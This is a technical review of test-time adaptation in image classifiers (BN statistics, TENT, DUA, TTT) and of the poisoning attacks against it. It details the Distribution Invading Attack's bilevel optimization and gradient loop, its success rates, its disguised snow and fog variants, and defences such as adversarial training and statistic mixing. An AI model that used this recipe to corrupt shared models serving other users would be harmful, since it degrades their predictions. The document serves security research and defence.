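# Poisoning attacks on test-time adaptation in image classifiers, and what they imply for language models that write to memory

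## How an image classifier adapts to the images it receives

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a family of techniques for updating a trained image classifier while people are using it. An ordinary classifier's parameters stay fixed after training, so it always classifies the same image the same way. A classifier with TTA keeps adjusting some of its parameters to the images it receives, in order to recover accuracy on images that look unlike the training data. The incoming images have no labels, so the adjustment relies on indirect signals, such as the statistics of a batch of images or the model's confidence in its own predictions. Most of the basic methods date from 2019 to 2023. Because the model adapts to the images it receives, anyone who submits one gains some influence over how it classifies other people's images. Researchers have published attacks that exploit this influence since 2023.

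### Distribution shift and the corrupted-image benchmarks

TTA addresses distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The training (source) distribution of images $x$ and labels $y$ is $p_S(x,y)$, and the distribution in use (target) is $p_T(x,y)$. Under *covariate shift*, the images change, so $p_S(x)\neq p_T(x)$, but the right label for a given image does not, so $p_S(y\mid x)=p_T(y\mid x)$. For example, fog changes how a car looks, but the right label is still "car". Under *label shift*, the proportions of the classes change instead. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a medical model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased cases and then used in a region where the disease is common. The survey covers only covariate shift, as does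 most of the work on attacks.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and damaged them with 15 algorithms in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Each algorithm runs at five severities, so the resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, contains 75 damaged copies of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C does the same to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are small pictures in ten classes, and CIFAR-100-C does the same to CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

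Papers on adaptation often report results only at severity 5, the harshest level. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, excludes severity 5 when it uses ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. The usual summary score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, one divides the sum of the model's error rates over the five severities by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network. The mCE is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, misclassifies 23.9% of clean ImageNet images and has an mCE of 76.7%.

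Error rates before adaptation vary widely between networks. In *The Norm Must Go On*, Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021) tested two networks without adaptation on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. One got 49.2% of the images wrong and the other 18.3%. On ImageNet-C at the same severity, a small ResNet-18 got 86.2% wrong. A report that an attack raises the error rate to 40% therefore means little unless the reader knows the source model (the trained model before any adaptation) and its error rate without an attack.

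### Batch normalization with the test batch's own statistics

Much of TTA works through one component. *Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced a layer of that name (BN) to speed up training, and matched a leading ImageNet network in 7% of the training steps. For each feature $x$ that a network computes, the layer outputs

$$\mathrm{BN}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and shift that the network learns. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch of images, and the layer keeps a running average of both. In normal use, the layer applies those stored averages without updating them. The prediction for one image therefore does not depend on the other images in its batch, as *Evaluating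 Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) points out.

TTA gives that independence up. The reason is that corruption moves the features: in fog, many of them arrive with a different mean and a different spread, and the stored averages no longer centre them. Later layers then receive values outside the range they met in training. Nado and colleagues recompute the statistics on whatever batch is at hand. For a batch of $B$ images with feature maps of height $H$ and width $W$,

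$$\mu=\frac{1}{BHW}\sum_{b,h,w}x_{bhw},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{BHW}\sum_{b,h,w}(x_{bhw}-\mu)^2 .$$

This takes one changed line of code. It needs no labels and no gradients, and nothing survives into the next batch.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, proposed a compromise at the same time. They mix the stored training mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of $n$ test images:

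$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t ,$$

and treat the variance the same way. $N$ acts as a number of imaginary training images. At $N=0$ the layer ignores the training statistics, and as $N$ grows it returns to the ordinary frozen layer. With full adaptation the mCE of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7% to 62.2%, and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. At $N=0$ it took about eight images to beat the unadapted model, and most of the gain had arrived by 16 to 32.

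Adaptation does not always help. Schneider and colleagues found no gain for a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7% before adaptation, 51.6% after), and a larger version got slightly worse. Nado and colleagues saw weaker results under more natural kinds of shift than under the synthetic corruptions.

### Running statistics

A batch of test images is not always available. A car's camera delivers one frame at a time. The method of Mirza and colleagues, Dynamic Unsupervised Adaptation (DUA), therefore starts from the training statistics and nudges them with each new image. It makes a small batch out of the image by flipping, cropping and rotating copies of it (64 copies in most of the experiments), computes the mean $\mu_k$ of that batch, and updates

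$$\hat\mu_k=(1-m_k)\,\hat\mu_{k-1}+m_k\,\mu_k,\qquad m_k=\rho_k+\zeta,\qquad \rho_k=\omega\,\rho_{k-1},$$

with the same rule for the variance. The default values are $\rho_0=0.1$, $\omega=0.94$ and $\zeta=0.005$. So the first image moves the statistics about 10% of the way towards its own, the fiftieth just under 1%, and no image ever counts for less than 0.5%. Early arrivals have the most say.

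DUA uses no gradients and changes no learned weights. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, it cut the weaker network's error from 49.2% to 26.8%, compared with 32.9% when the statistics were recomputed on the entire test set. Across 300 random orderings of the images, performance levelled off after about 100 images. Unlike the batch-only methods, DUA carries its running statistics over from one image to the next.

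### Learning from the model's own predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and trained part of the network during use. Their signal is entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. For predicted probabilities $p_c$,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c ,$$

which is zero when all the probability sits on one class and highest when the model is entirely unsure. Their method, TENT, takes each incoming batch, computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from it as above, and makes its predictions. It then averages $H$ over the batch and takes one gradient step on the BN scales and shifts:

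$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial\gamma},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta-\eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial\beta},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. These parameters make up less than 1% of the model. Because the step comes after the predictions, it affects the next batch and not the present one.

With two classes it is easy to see what the step does. Let $z$ be the model's score in favour of the first class, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Then

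$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z}=-z\,p(1-p),$$

and going downhill on $H$ pushes $z$ further in whatever direction it already leans. The rule strengthens the current guess, right or wrong. This is self-training: the model's predictions serve as labels for its own next update.

Wang and colleagues support this idea by showing that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct on CIFAR-100-C, so the guesses being strengthened are good on balance. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the unadapted model had 40.8% error, which fell to 17.3% with batch statistics alone and 14.3% with TENT. For CIFAR-100-C, the figures were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the batch statistics, and the gradient steps add a smaller part. The method increases error when the early guesses are mostly wrong. On a shift from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, error rose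 from 71.3% to 79.8%. Even without an attacker, self-training can collapse so that the model stops predicting some classes. The correlation between confidence and correctness holds for ordinary images, but an attacker can send other kinds of images.

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, tried to make the rule more tolerant of wrong guesses. In their robust pseudo-labelling (RPL), a "teacher" copy of the model picks the most probable class $i$ for each image, and the "student" copy takes a gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to reduce

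$$\ell=\frac{1-p_i^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1,$$

where $p_i$ is the student's probability for the chosen class. The teacher then takes over the student's parameters, either after every step or after every pass through the data. As $q$ approaches 0 the loss becomes the usual cross-entropy, $-\log p_i$. For larger $q$, its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient times $p_i^{\,q}$, so images on which the model is unsure count for less. At $q=0.5$, for instance, a pseudo-label with probability 0.9 keeps 95% of its weight and one with probability 0.3 keeps 55%. That helps against honest mistakes. It gives no protection against an image that the model misreads with high confidence.

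### Test-time training on a rotation task

The oldest of these methods uses neither entropy nor batch statistics. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the network a second job for which labels come free. Test-time training (TTT) turns a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has the network work out the angle. The network is Y-shaped: a shared stem extracts features, one branch names the object and the other names the angle. Its developers train both branches together on

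$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,l_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e)+l_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)\,\big],$$

where $\theta_e$ is the stem, $\theta_m$ the main branch with its loss $l_m$, and $\theta_s$ the rotation branch with its loss $l_s$. When a test image $x$ arrives, the system makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of it, adjusts the stem to lower $l_s(x)$, and only then classifies the image.

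TTT has two versions, and the difference between them matters a lot for security. The standard version takes ten gradient steps for each image and then discards the adjusted stem. The online version takes one step and keeps the result as the starting point for the next image. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the online version was often more than ten percentage points more accurate than the same jointly trained network without adaptation, and on ImageNet-C its accuracy was still rising after 50,000 images. Sun and colleagues also replaced BN with group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image, so images from different users never share a mean in their system. TTT requires a rotation branch to be built into the model before training, whereas TENT and the BN methods work on an already trained model, a setting that Wang and colleagues named *fully* test-time adaptation.

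### Later additions, and what researchers use now

Four later methods come up again and again in the work on attacks.

- EATA, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, filters the images that may update a TENT-like model, skipping those with high entropy and those whose predictions resemble what it has already seen, and penalizes changes to weights that matter for the original data.
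- SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), also filters by entropy, takes sharpness-aware steps (which look for settings where a small change in the weights barely alters the entropy), and restores the initial weights if average entropy drops suspiciously low.
- CoTTA, from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), takes its pseudo-labels from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's, and resets a small random share of weights to their source values.
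- ROID, from the 2023 paper *Universal test-time adaptation through weight ensembling, diversity weighting, and prior correction*, gives images different weights in the loss and keeps pulling the model back by averaging its weights with those of the source model.

The field began between 2019 and 2023 and has grown since. Maharana and colleagues sort the methods of 2026 into three families. One changes the objective (entropy, pseudo-labels, restoring parameters), another limits which parts of the model may change (normalization layers, selected parameters), and the third adds structure, such as teacher–student pairs, small adapter modules or learned visual prompts. The early methods are still reference points. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) uses BN adaptation, TENT and EATA as its three representative methods, and *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR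 with a term that keeps the model's features from collapsing. However, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), which studies a model that matches images with text, found that normalization-layer methods such as SAR are strong on corruptions but less competitive on natural shifts and fine-grained categories.

The uses described so far are all in research, and there is less evidence that TTA has been deployed. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) write in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* that TTA is already used in security-sensitive settings such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis, but their reference for driving is the DUA paper, which tested a detector on driving datasets with artificial fog and rain.

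### How one user's image reaches another's

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) traced the influence of one image on another to two places in these algorithms.

The first route is the shared mean and variance. Take one feature over a batch of 100 images, and suppose that on 95 benign ones (images from ordinary users, which no attacker has altered) it has mean 0 and variance 1. An attacker supplies the other five, each with the value 10. The batch mean becomes 0.5 and the variance 5.7. A benign image whose value was 2 now comes out of the normalization at about 0.63 instead of about 2. The same thing happens to every feature in every BN layer, and each layer passes its distortion on to the next. An attacker's images can share a batch with other users' images because, as Nado and colleagues describe, prediction services group incoming requests,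 sometimes thousands a second, to run graphics processors more cheaply. The effect ends with the batch, so an attack by this route is called an *instant* attack.

The other route is through shared weights. When TENT or RPL takes a gradient step on a batch containing malicious images, the altered $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stay in the model and affect predictions for later batches. DUA's running statistics carry influence forward in the same way. Such an attack is *cumulative* because many small changes can add up. By default, TENT updates the weights only after making predictions for the batch. Wu and colleagues describe TTA as updating the model before predicting, and in that order malicious images affect their own batch by both routes.

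| Method | Images per update | What changes | What later images inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics alone | a batch | $\mu,\sigma^2$ | nothing |
| DUA | one, with altered copies | running $\mu,\sigma^2$ | running $\mu,\sigma^2$ |
| TENT | a batch | $\mu,\sigma^2,\gamma,\beta$ | $\gamma,\beta$ |
| RPL | a batch | $\mu,\sigma^2,\gamma,\beta$ | $\gamma,\beta$ |
| TTT, standard | one, with altered copies | feature stem | nothing |
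| TTT, online | one, with altered copies | feature stem | feature stem |

Wu and colleagues exclude single-image methods from their study because, they argue, these methods predict each image independently, which avoids the risk, and usually perform worse. Their argument about risk holds for methods that also reset the model after each image, such as standard TTT. DUA and online TTT adapt to one image at a time but keep the changes, so each image still influences later predictions. Resetting the model after each prediction would prevent this, but these two methods get part of their accuracy from keeping the changes.

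The benchmarks reveal little about either route. Wang and colleagues shuffle the test images before adapting the model, and Sun and colleagues do the same in their online experiments, so the model receives a well-mixed stream in which no sender is trying to manipulate it.

### Evasion, training-time poisoning and test-time poisoning

Attacks on classifiers existed long before TTA, and the older kinds work differently. In an *evasion* attack the attacker alters an image so that the model misreads that same image. The simplest recipe is

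$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big),$$

which shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$ of the classifier $f$ on the true label $y$. The model does not change, and the next user notices nothing. Hendrycks and Dietterich set this apart from what their benchmarks measure: corruption robustness concerns average performance under common damage, adversarial robustness the worst case within a small budget of change.

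In *training-time poisoning*, the attacker plants samples in the model's training data. The damage is lasting and can affect anyone's images, but the attacker has to plant the samples before training starts.

*Test-time poisoning* combines features of both. The attacker sends unlabelled images to a running model the same way other users do. The model adapts to these images and then misclassifies unaltered images from other users. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical setting as a single online model that serves both the attacker and benign users.

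The first two attack papers lean different ways on whether poisoning a model at test time is easier than poisoning its training set. Wu and colleagues stress that it is easier to carry out in practice because it needs only unlabelled test data. Cong and colleagues call it harder to succeed at. A poisoned training sample passes through the model many times, while a test image usually gets a single update, which changes only some of the parameters. Benign images in the same stream also counteract the poisoned ones, and a long run of odd queries may expose the attacker. The two positions are compatible, since poisoned test images are easier to supply but each one has less effect. Su and colleagues add that a model that adapts changes with every query, so an attacker cannot test inputs repeatedly against a fixed model, as query-based evasion attacks do.

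## The Distribution Invading Attack on other images in the same batch

Wu and colleagues' Distribution Invading Attack (DIA), the first published attack on TTA, exploits the shared batch. The attacker submits a few crafted images, which cause the model to misclassify other, unaltered images in the same batch. DIA is an instant attack because Wu and colleagues measure the damage in the batch that contains the malicious images.

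### What the attacker knows and wants

DIA is a white-box attack. The attacker knows the model's current parameters, including any changes left by earlier batches, and can read the benign images in the batch but not alter them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a malicious insider might have such access. The attacker cannot access the training data or process, and in most of the experiments does not need to know which TTA method the victim uses.

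The attacker can pursue one of three goals:

- In a *targeted* attack, the model should give one particular benign image one particular wrong label.
- In an *indiscriminate* attack, the model should misclassify as many benign images in the batch as possible.
- In a *stealthy targeted* attack, the model should mislabel the target while its accuracy on the rest of the batch stays high, so that nobody notices.

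The indiscriminate and stealthy attacks also require the correct labels of the benign images. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, object that even an insider would see only the model's predictions, because nobody has labelled the incoming images. When they ran the indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10-C without true labels, it lost most of its effect. They then designed a loss that uses distances between the model's internal features instead of labels, and the resulting attack was roughly as effective as the original. So the lack of labels does not make the model safe. The objection does not apply to the targeted attack, which uses only the wrong label that the attacker has picked.

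The attacker also has to see the benign images, run hundreds of optimization steps on them and submit the results before the service processes the batch. In one ImageNet-C test with five malicious images, the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 64% when the attacker had to guess at the benign images.

### The two-level optimization problem

Let the batch $X$ consist of malicious images $X_{\text{mal}}$ and benign images $X_{\text{ben}}$. The model's parameters fall into three groups: the BN means and variances $\theta_B$, the weights $\theta_A$ that the TTA method updates (here the BN scales and shifts), and the fixed remainder $\theta_F$. The attacker looks for the images that solve

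$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f(\cdot\,;\theta^*(X))\big),\qquad \theta^*(X)=\theta_A^*\cup\theta_B'\cup\theta_F ,$$

where the adapted parameters themselves depend on the batch:

$$\theta_B'=\{\mu(X),\sigma^2(X)\},\qquad \theta_A^*=\arg\min_{\theta_A}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TTA}}(X;\theta_A,\theta_B',\theta_F).$$

This is a bilevel problem. The attacker minimizes one loss over the images, and every candidate image changes the outcome of a second minimization, which the TTA method performs. Most TTA methods take a single gradient step per batch, so this inner minimization reduces to $\theta_A'=\theta_A-\eta\,\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{TTA}}/\partial\theta_A$.

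The three goals differ only in the attack loss. With $\ell$ for cross-entropy, $x_{\text{tgt}}$ for the target image and $\dot y$ for the wrong label the attacker wants, the targeted loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}=\ell\big(f(x_{\text{tgt}};\theta^*),\dot y\big).$$

The indiscriminate loss rewards errors on every benign image, whose correct labels are $y_{\text{ben}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}=-\,\ell\big(f(X_{\text{ben}};\theta^*),y_{\text{ben}}\big).$$

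The stealthy loss adds a penalty to the targeted one for mistakes on the other benign images $X_{\text{oth}}$, with a weight $\omega$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}=\ell\big(f(x_{\text{tgt}};\theta^*),\dot y\big)+\omega\,\ell\big(f(X_{\text{oth}};\theta^*),y_{\text{oth}}\big).$$

Wu and colleagues solve all three with projected gradient descent, a standard recipe for evasion attacks. Starting from a change $\delta=0$ to the malicious images, the loop runs as follows:

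1. Combine the current malicious images with the benign ones.
2. Compute the BN means and variances of the whole batch, layer by layer.
3. In the full version, also take the TTA method's gradient step on $\theta_A$.
4. Compute the attack loss, find its gradient with respect to the malicious pixels, and update
$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}})\big).$$

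The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 and, if the attacker wants the change to be small, keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The experiments use 500 steps of size $\alpha=1/255$, enough for a pixel to cross its whole range. Unlike an ordinary evasion attack, which changes an image using the gradient of the loss on that same image, this attack changes one image using the gradient of the loss on another. This is possible only because the model's parameters depend on both images.

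### Why the shortcut leaves an attack on batch statistics

Step 3 takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to differentiate through the victim's gradient step, so Wu and colleagues skip it in most experiments and treat the updated weights as equal to the old ones, $\theta_A'\approx\theta_A$. With the weights fixed, the malicious images can affect the target's prediction only through the shared means and variances, which makes DIA an attack on BN statistics. With this approximation, the attacker also doesn't need to know the victim's TTA method, because the methods tested differ in how they update weights but all normalize with the current batch.

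The shortcut is nearly as effective as the full version, which took about ten times as long. Their success rates usually differed by less than one percentage point, and the largest gap was about 2.5 points, in favour of the full version.

That result depends on the victim taking one small step. When Wu and colleagues raised TENT's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005 on ImageNet-C, the success rate of five malicious images fell from 75.7% to 52.0%. Taking five adaptation steps per batch instead of one lowered it to 58.1%. With 20 malicious images, the attack still succeeded in at least 98% of trials under either change. The larger learning rate also reduced the model's accuracy on corrupted images by about four points. These tests used the shortcut, so part of the drop in success rate may come from the attacker's approximation getting worse, and an attacker who ran the full version might recover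 some of it.

For a single layer, the influence of one image on another has a simple form. Take one feature in a batch of $n$ values with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and write $z=(x-\mu)/\sigma$ for a normalized value. If the next layer gives this feature the weight $w$, the target's output $f$ responds to a malicious value $x_i$ as

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=-\frac{w}{n\sigma}\,\big(1+z_{\text{tgt}}\,z_i\big).$$

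The 1 in the bracket comes from the shift in the mean, and the product comes from the change in the standard deviation. (The published derivation ends with a minus sign in the bracket, but the line before it gives a plus.) Because of the factor $1/n$, one value has little effect in a large batch. An attacker makes up for that by using more images and by exploiting the thousands of features that each image influences at once.

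### Ten values, one of them malicious

An example shows how large the effect can be. Each image in a batch has one feature value, and the nine benign images have the values $-2,-1.5,-1,\dots,1.5,2$. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{15/9}\approx1.29$, so normalization turns a value of 1 into $1/1.29\approx0.77$.

Now add a malicious image with the value 100. The new mean is

$$\mu=\frac{0+100}{10}=10,$$

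and the new variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{15+100^2}{10}-10^2=901.5,\qquad \sigma\approx30.0 .$$

The benign value of 1 now becomes $(1-10)/30.0\approx-0.30$. Its sign has changed even though nobody altered its image. Before the attack, the benign values ranged from $-1.55$ to $1.55$ after normalization. Now they all lie between $-0.40$ and $-0.27$, so the feature barely distinguishes the nine images from one another.

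Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, prove that a single malicious value can move a mean as far as the attacker likes. The normalized values do not move without limit, however, because the standard deviation grows along with the mean. If the attacker replaces 100 with a million, every benign value ends up close to $-1/3$. More generally, when $k$ of $n$ values sit at the same distant point, the benign values approach

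$$-\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}} ,$$

which is about $-0.23$ when 5% of the batch is malicious and $-0.5$ when 20% is. The limit depends on the malicious *share* of the batch and not on the batch size.

The real attack is more precise than this example. In a convolutional network, each image contributes a map of values to each mean, and the attacker can produce only feature values that valid pixels can produce. A targeted attack also has to push many features in the directions that lead to the chosen label, which the attacker finds with the gradient loop.

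### How often the targeted attack succeeds

Wu and colleagues tested DIA on batches of 200 images at corruption severity 3, using a 26-layer ResNet for the two CIFAR benchmarks and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. Each batch was one trial, with a target image and a wrong label chosen at random. There were 750 trials per CIFAR benchmark and 375 for ImageNet-C. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model gave the target the label the attacker wanted. Chance adds almost nothing to this rate. On CIFAR-10-C, for example, the model's error rate without an attack was 10.7%, which averages about 1% for each of the nine wrong labels.

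The six victims were batch statistics alone, TENT, and four self-training methods that use pseudo-labels, RPL among them.

| Benchmark | Malicious images out of 200 | Batch statistics alone | TENT | Four pseudo-label methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% | 23.2–25.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7% | 45.7–49.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% | 82.9–86.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8% | 26.4% | 26.1–32.1% |
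| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7% | 72.8% | 71.6–87.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100% | 100% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% | 57.9–69.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 92.8–96.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On ImageNet-C, an attacker who controls 5% of the batch nearly always gets the chosen label. On CIFAR-10-C, the same share works in about a quarter of trials, and the attacker needs 20% of the batch to succeed in 83% to 93% of them. To get close to 100%, the attacker had to control 64 images on CIFAR-10-C, 32 on CIFAR-100-C and 16 on ImageNet-C. Those 64 images are about a third of the batch, which is a lot to control on a busy service, so the CIFAR-10-C result is much less alarming than the ImageNet-C result.

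Updating the weights made methods only slightly less vulnerable. The method that relies on batch statistics alone was the most vulnerable in nearly every row, as expected, since the shortcut tunes the attack to that mechanism.

The proportion of malicious images in a batch mattered more than their number. Wu and colleagues kept the proportion at 10% and varied the batch size from 10 to 200. Against models that adapted only their batch statistics, the attack's success rate stayed between 55% and 61% on CIFAR-10-C and at practically 100% on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-100-C it rose from 75% in the smallest batches to 94% in the largest. In a batch of ten ImageNet-C images, a single malicious image could therefore control the label of another image almost every time. Small batches offer little protection to a user whose images are processed alongside an attacker's.

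Success also depended on how confident the model already was. Against TTA that uses only batch statistics on ImageNet-C, five malicious images succeeded in every trial with defocus blur, but in only 48% of trials with changed brightness, the corruption that the model handles best. Success rose with the severity of the corruption, so the attack works best on the badly shifted images that TTA is meant for.

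The choice of network had a less regular effect. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, DIA succeeded in 92.8% of trials against the ResNet and 79.1% against VGG-19, an older design with fewer BN layers (16, compared with 28). With ten malicious images, it succeeded in only 25.9% of trials against the ResNet and 41.7% against VGG-19. Wu and colleagues conclude that more BN layers make a model more vulnerable once there are enough malicious images. This is a guess, because they tested only three networks, which also differ in other ways.

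Filtering out unreliable images did not stop the attack either. Wu and colleagues ran DIA against ETA, the part of EATA that selects which images may update the weights. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images succeeded in 81.6% of trials against ETA, compared with 98.7% against TENT, but 20 images succeeded against ETA in 99.5% of trials. On both CIFAR benchmarks, ETA was as vulnerable as TENT or more so. Every image in the batch still contributes to the mean and variance, including those the filter excludes from the gradient step.

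### Damage to the whole batch

Wu and colleagues report the error rate on the benign images in the batch for the indiscriminate attack. With batch statistics alone, 20 malicious images raised this error rate from 47.8% to 79.0% on ImageNet-C. Forty malicious images raised it from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.5% to 58.4% on CIFAR-100-C. TENT did only slightly better, with its error rate on ImageNet-C rising from 45.5% to 75.0%.

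Without adaptation, the same ResNet-50 has an error rate of 60.2% on ImageNet-C at severity 3. Five malicious images brought the adapting model's error rate to 57.4%, still slightly better than no adaptation, but ten brought it to 67.2%. An attacker with the right access and control of 5% of the batch can therefore make the adapting model less accurate than a frozen one.

### Attacks that are harder to notice

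A strong targeted attack can also cause wrong predictions on other images in the batch, which can reveal the attack. The stealthy loss reduces this side effect. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, a weight of $\omega=0.1$ limited the drop in accuracy on the other benign images to about two percentage points. On two of the three networks tested, the attack's success rate fell by roughly ten points but stayed above 75%. It fell much further on the third, a Wide ResNet.

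The malicious images may also look odd. In the main experiments, the attacker can submit any valid image, and one that starts as random noise still looks mostly like noise. An operator could reject such images before the model adapts to them. Wu and colleagues tried two ways to disguise them.

The first constraint limits how far each pixel may move from an ordinary corrupted photograph. At $\epsilon=8/255$, the change is nearly invisible. On ImageNet-C, the attack then needed 32 malicious images to get close to 100% success, twice as many as without the limit. At $\epsilon=32/255$, five malicious images did about as well as five unconstrained ones.

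The second disguise imitates the corruption already in the batch. The attacker takes a clean photograph, adds artificial snowflakes, and optimizes their brightness and direction instead of individual pixels. In a batch of snowy images, the result looks like one more snowy image. Twenty such images out of 200 succeeded in 60% to 68% of trials, depending on the TTA method, and a similar attack with artificial fog succeeded in 72% to 84%. Twenty unconstrained images succeed every time on ImageNet-C, so the disguise makes the attack less reliable, but an inspector looking for strange images would probably miss the disguised ones.

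### Models without batch normalization

Without BN, the shortcut of treating the weights as fixed fails, because if each image has its own statistics, changing one image does not affect the prediction for another. Wu and colleagues note that the attacker must include the inner weight update again for such models, but they do not report running the full two-level attack on one.

A simpler test in their appendix attacks test-time training with the rotation task, in a ResNet with group normalization, where images can affect one another only through the weights. The attacker submits ordinary images turned upside down, with no optimization. The rotation task creates its training labels on the assumption that each incoming image is upright, so an upside-down image gets the wrong label at every angle. Updating on these labels makes the shared feature stem worse.

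| Rotated images out of 200 | Benign error without attack | Benign error with attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 18.8% |
| 20 | 14.5% | 21.0% |
| 40 | 14.5% | 25.4% |

The dataset is CIFAR-10-C in the text but ImageNet-C in the table's caption. The low error without an attack fits only CIFAR-10-C. On that benchmark, the optimized indiscriminate attack on batch statistics added 17.3 points of error with 40 malicious images, compared with 10.9 points in this test. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. Even so, a crude attack that used no gradients and no knowledge of the other images did more than half as much damage through the weights alone. Removing BN prevents attacks through batch statistics but not through the weights, and this test doesn't show how much damage an optimized attack on the weights would do.

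### Defences, and what each leaves open

Wu and colleagues tried three defences, mostly on the victim that uses only batch statistics. They say they chose it because the shortcut attack ignores weight updates, so a defence might look stronger than it is when tested on a method that makes such updates. The results below therefore concern attacks through BN statistics, and defences against attacks through the weights remain largely untested.

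Adversarial training exposes the source model to evasion attacks while it learns, which makes its features less sensitive to small, deliberate changes in the input. The idea is that such a model should also tolerate disturbed statistics. On ImageNet-C, using two adversarially trained ResNet-50 models lowered the success rate of an attack with eight malicious images by about 80 percentage points. The protection fades as the attacker adds images. With 20 malicious images, the attack succeeded in 53% of trials against one model and 44% against the other. With 40, it succeeded in 93% and 78%.

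Whether adversarial training lowers accuracy depends on the benchmark. With batch statistics, the two models reach 53.5% and 53.1% on ImageNet-C, slightly above the ordinary ResNet-50 at 52.2%. On CIFAR-100-C, two adversarially trained networks reach 57.1% and 54.3%, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary one.

**Mixing in training statistics.** The second defence blends the batch's means and variances with those stored during training, which an attacker at test time cannot change. It uses the mixture that Schneider and colleagues proposed, but replaces their weight on the training statistics, $N/(N+n)$, with a fixed weight $\tau$. At $\tau=1$ the layer uses only training statistics, so neither the attack nor the adaptation has any effect. One sentence in the paper reverses the two ends of the scale, but the formula, the gradient analysis and the accuracy figures are all consistent with the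 reading given here.

| $\tau$ | Accuracy on ImageNet-C, ordinary model | Accuracy, two adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.2% | 53.1–53.5% |
| 0.4 | 52.8% | 53.2–53.5% |
| 0.6 | 53.3% | 52.5–52.9% |
| 0.8 | 52.2% | 48.8–49.6% |
| 0.9 | 49.2% | 42.7–43.6% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 30.7–31.0% |

Wu and colleagues choose $\tau=0.6$, with almost no loss of accuracy. Combined with an adversarially trained model, this setting cuts the success rate of an attack using 20 malicious images to about 20%.

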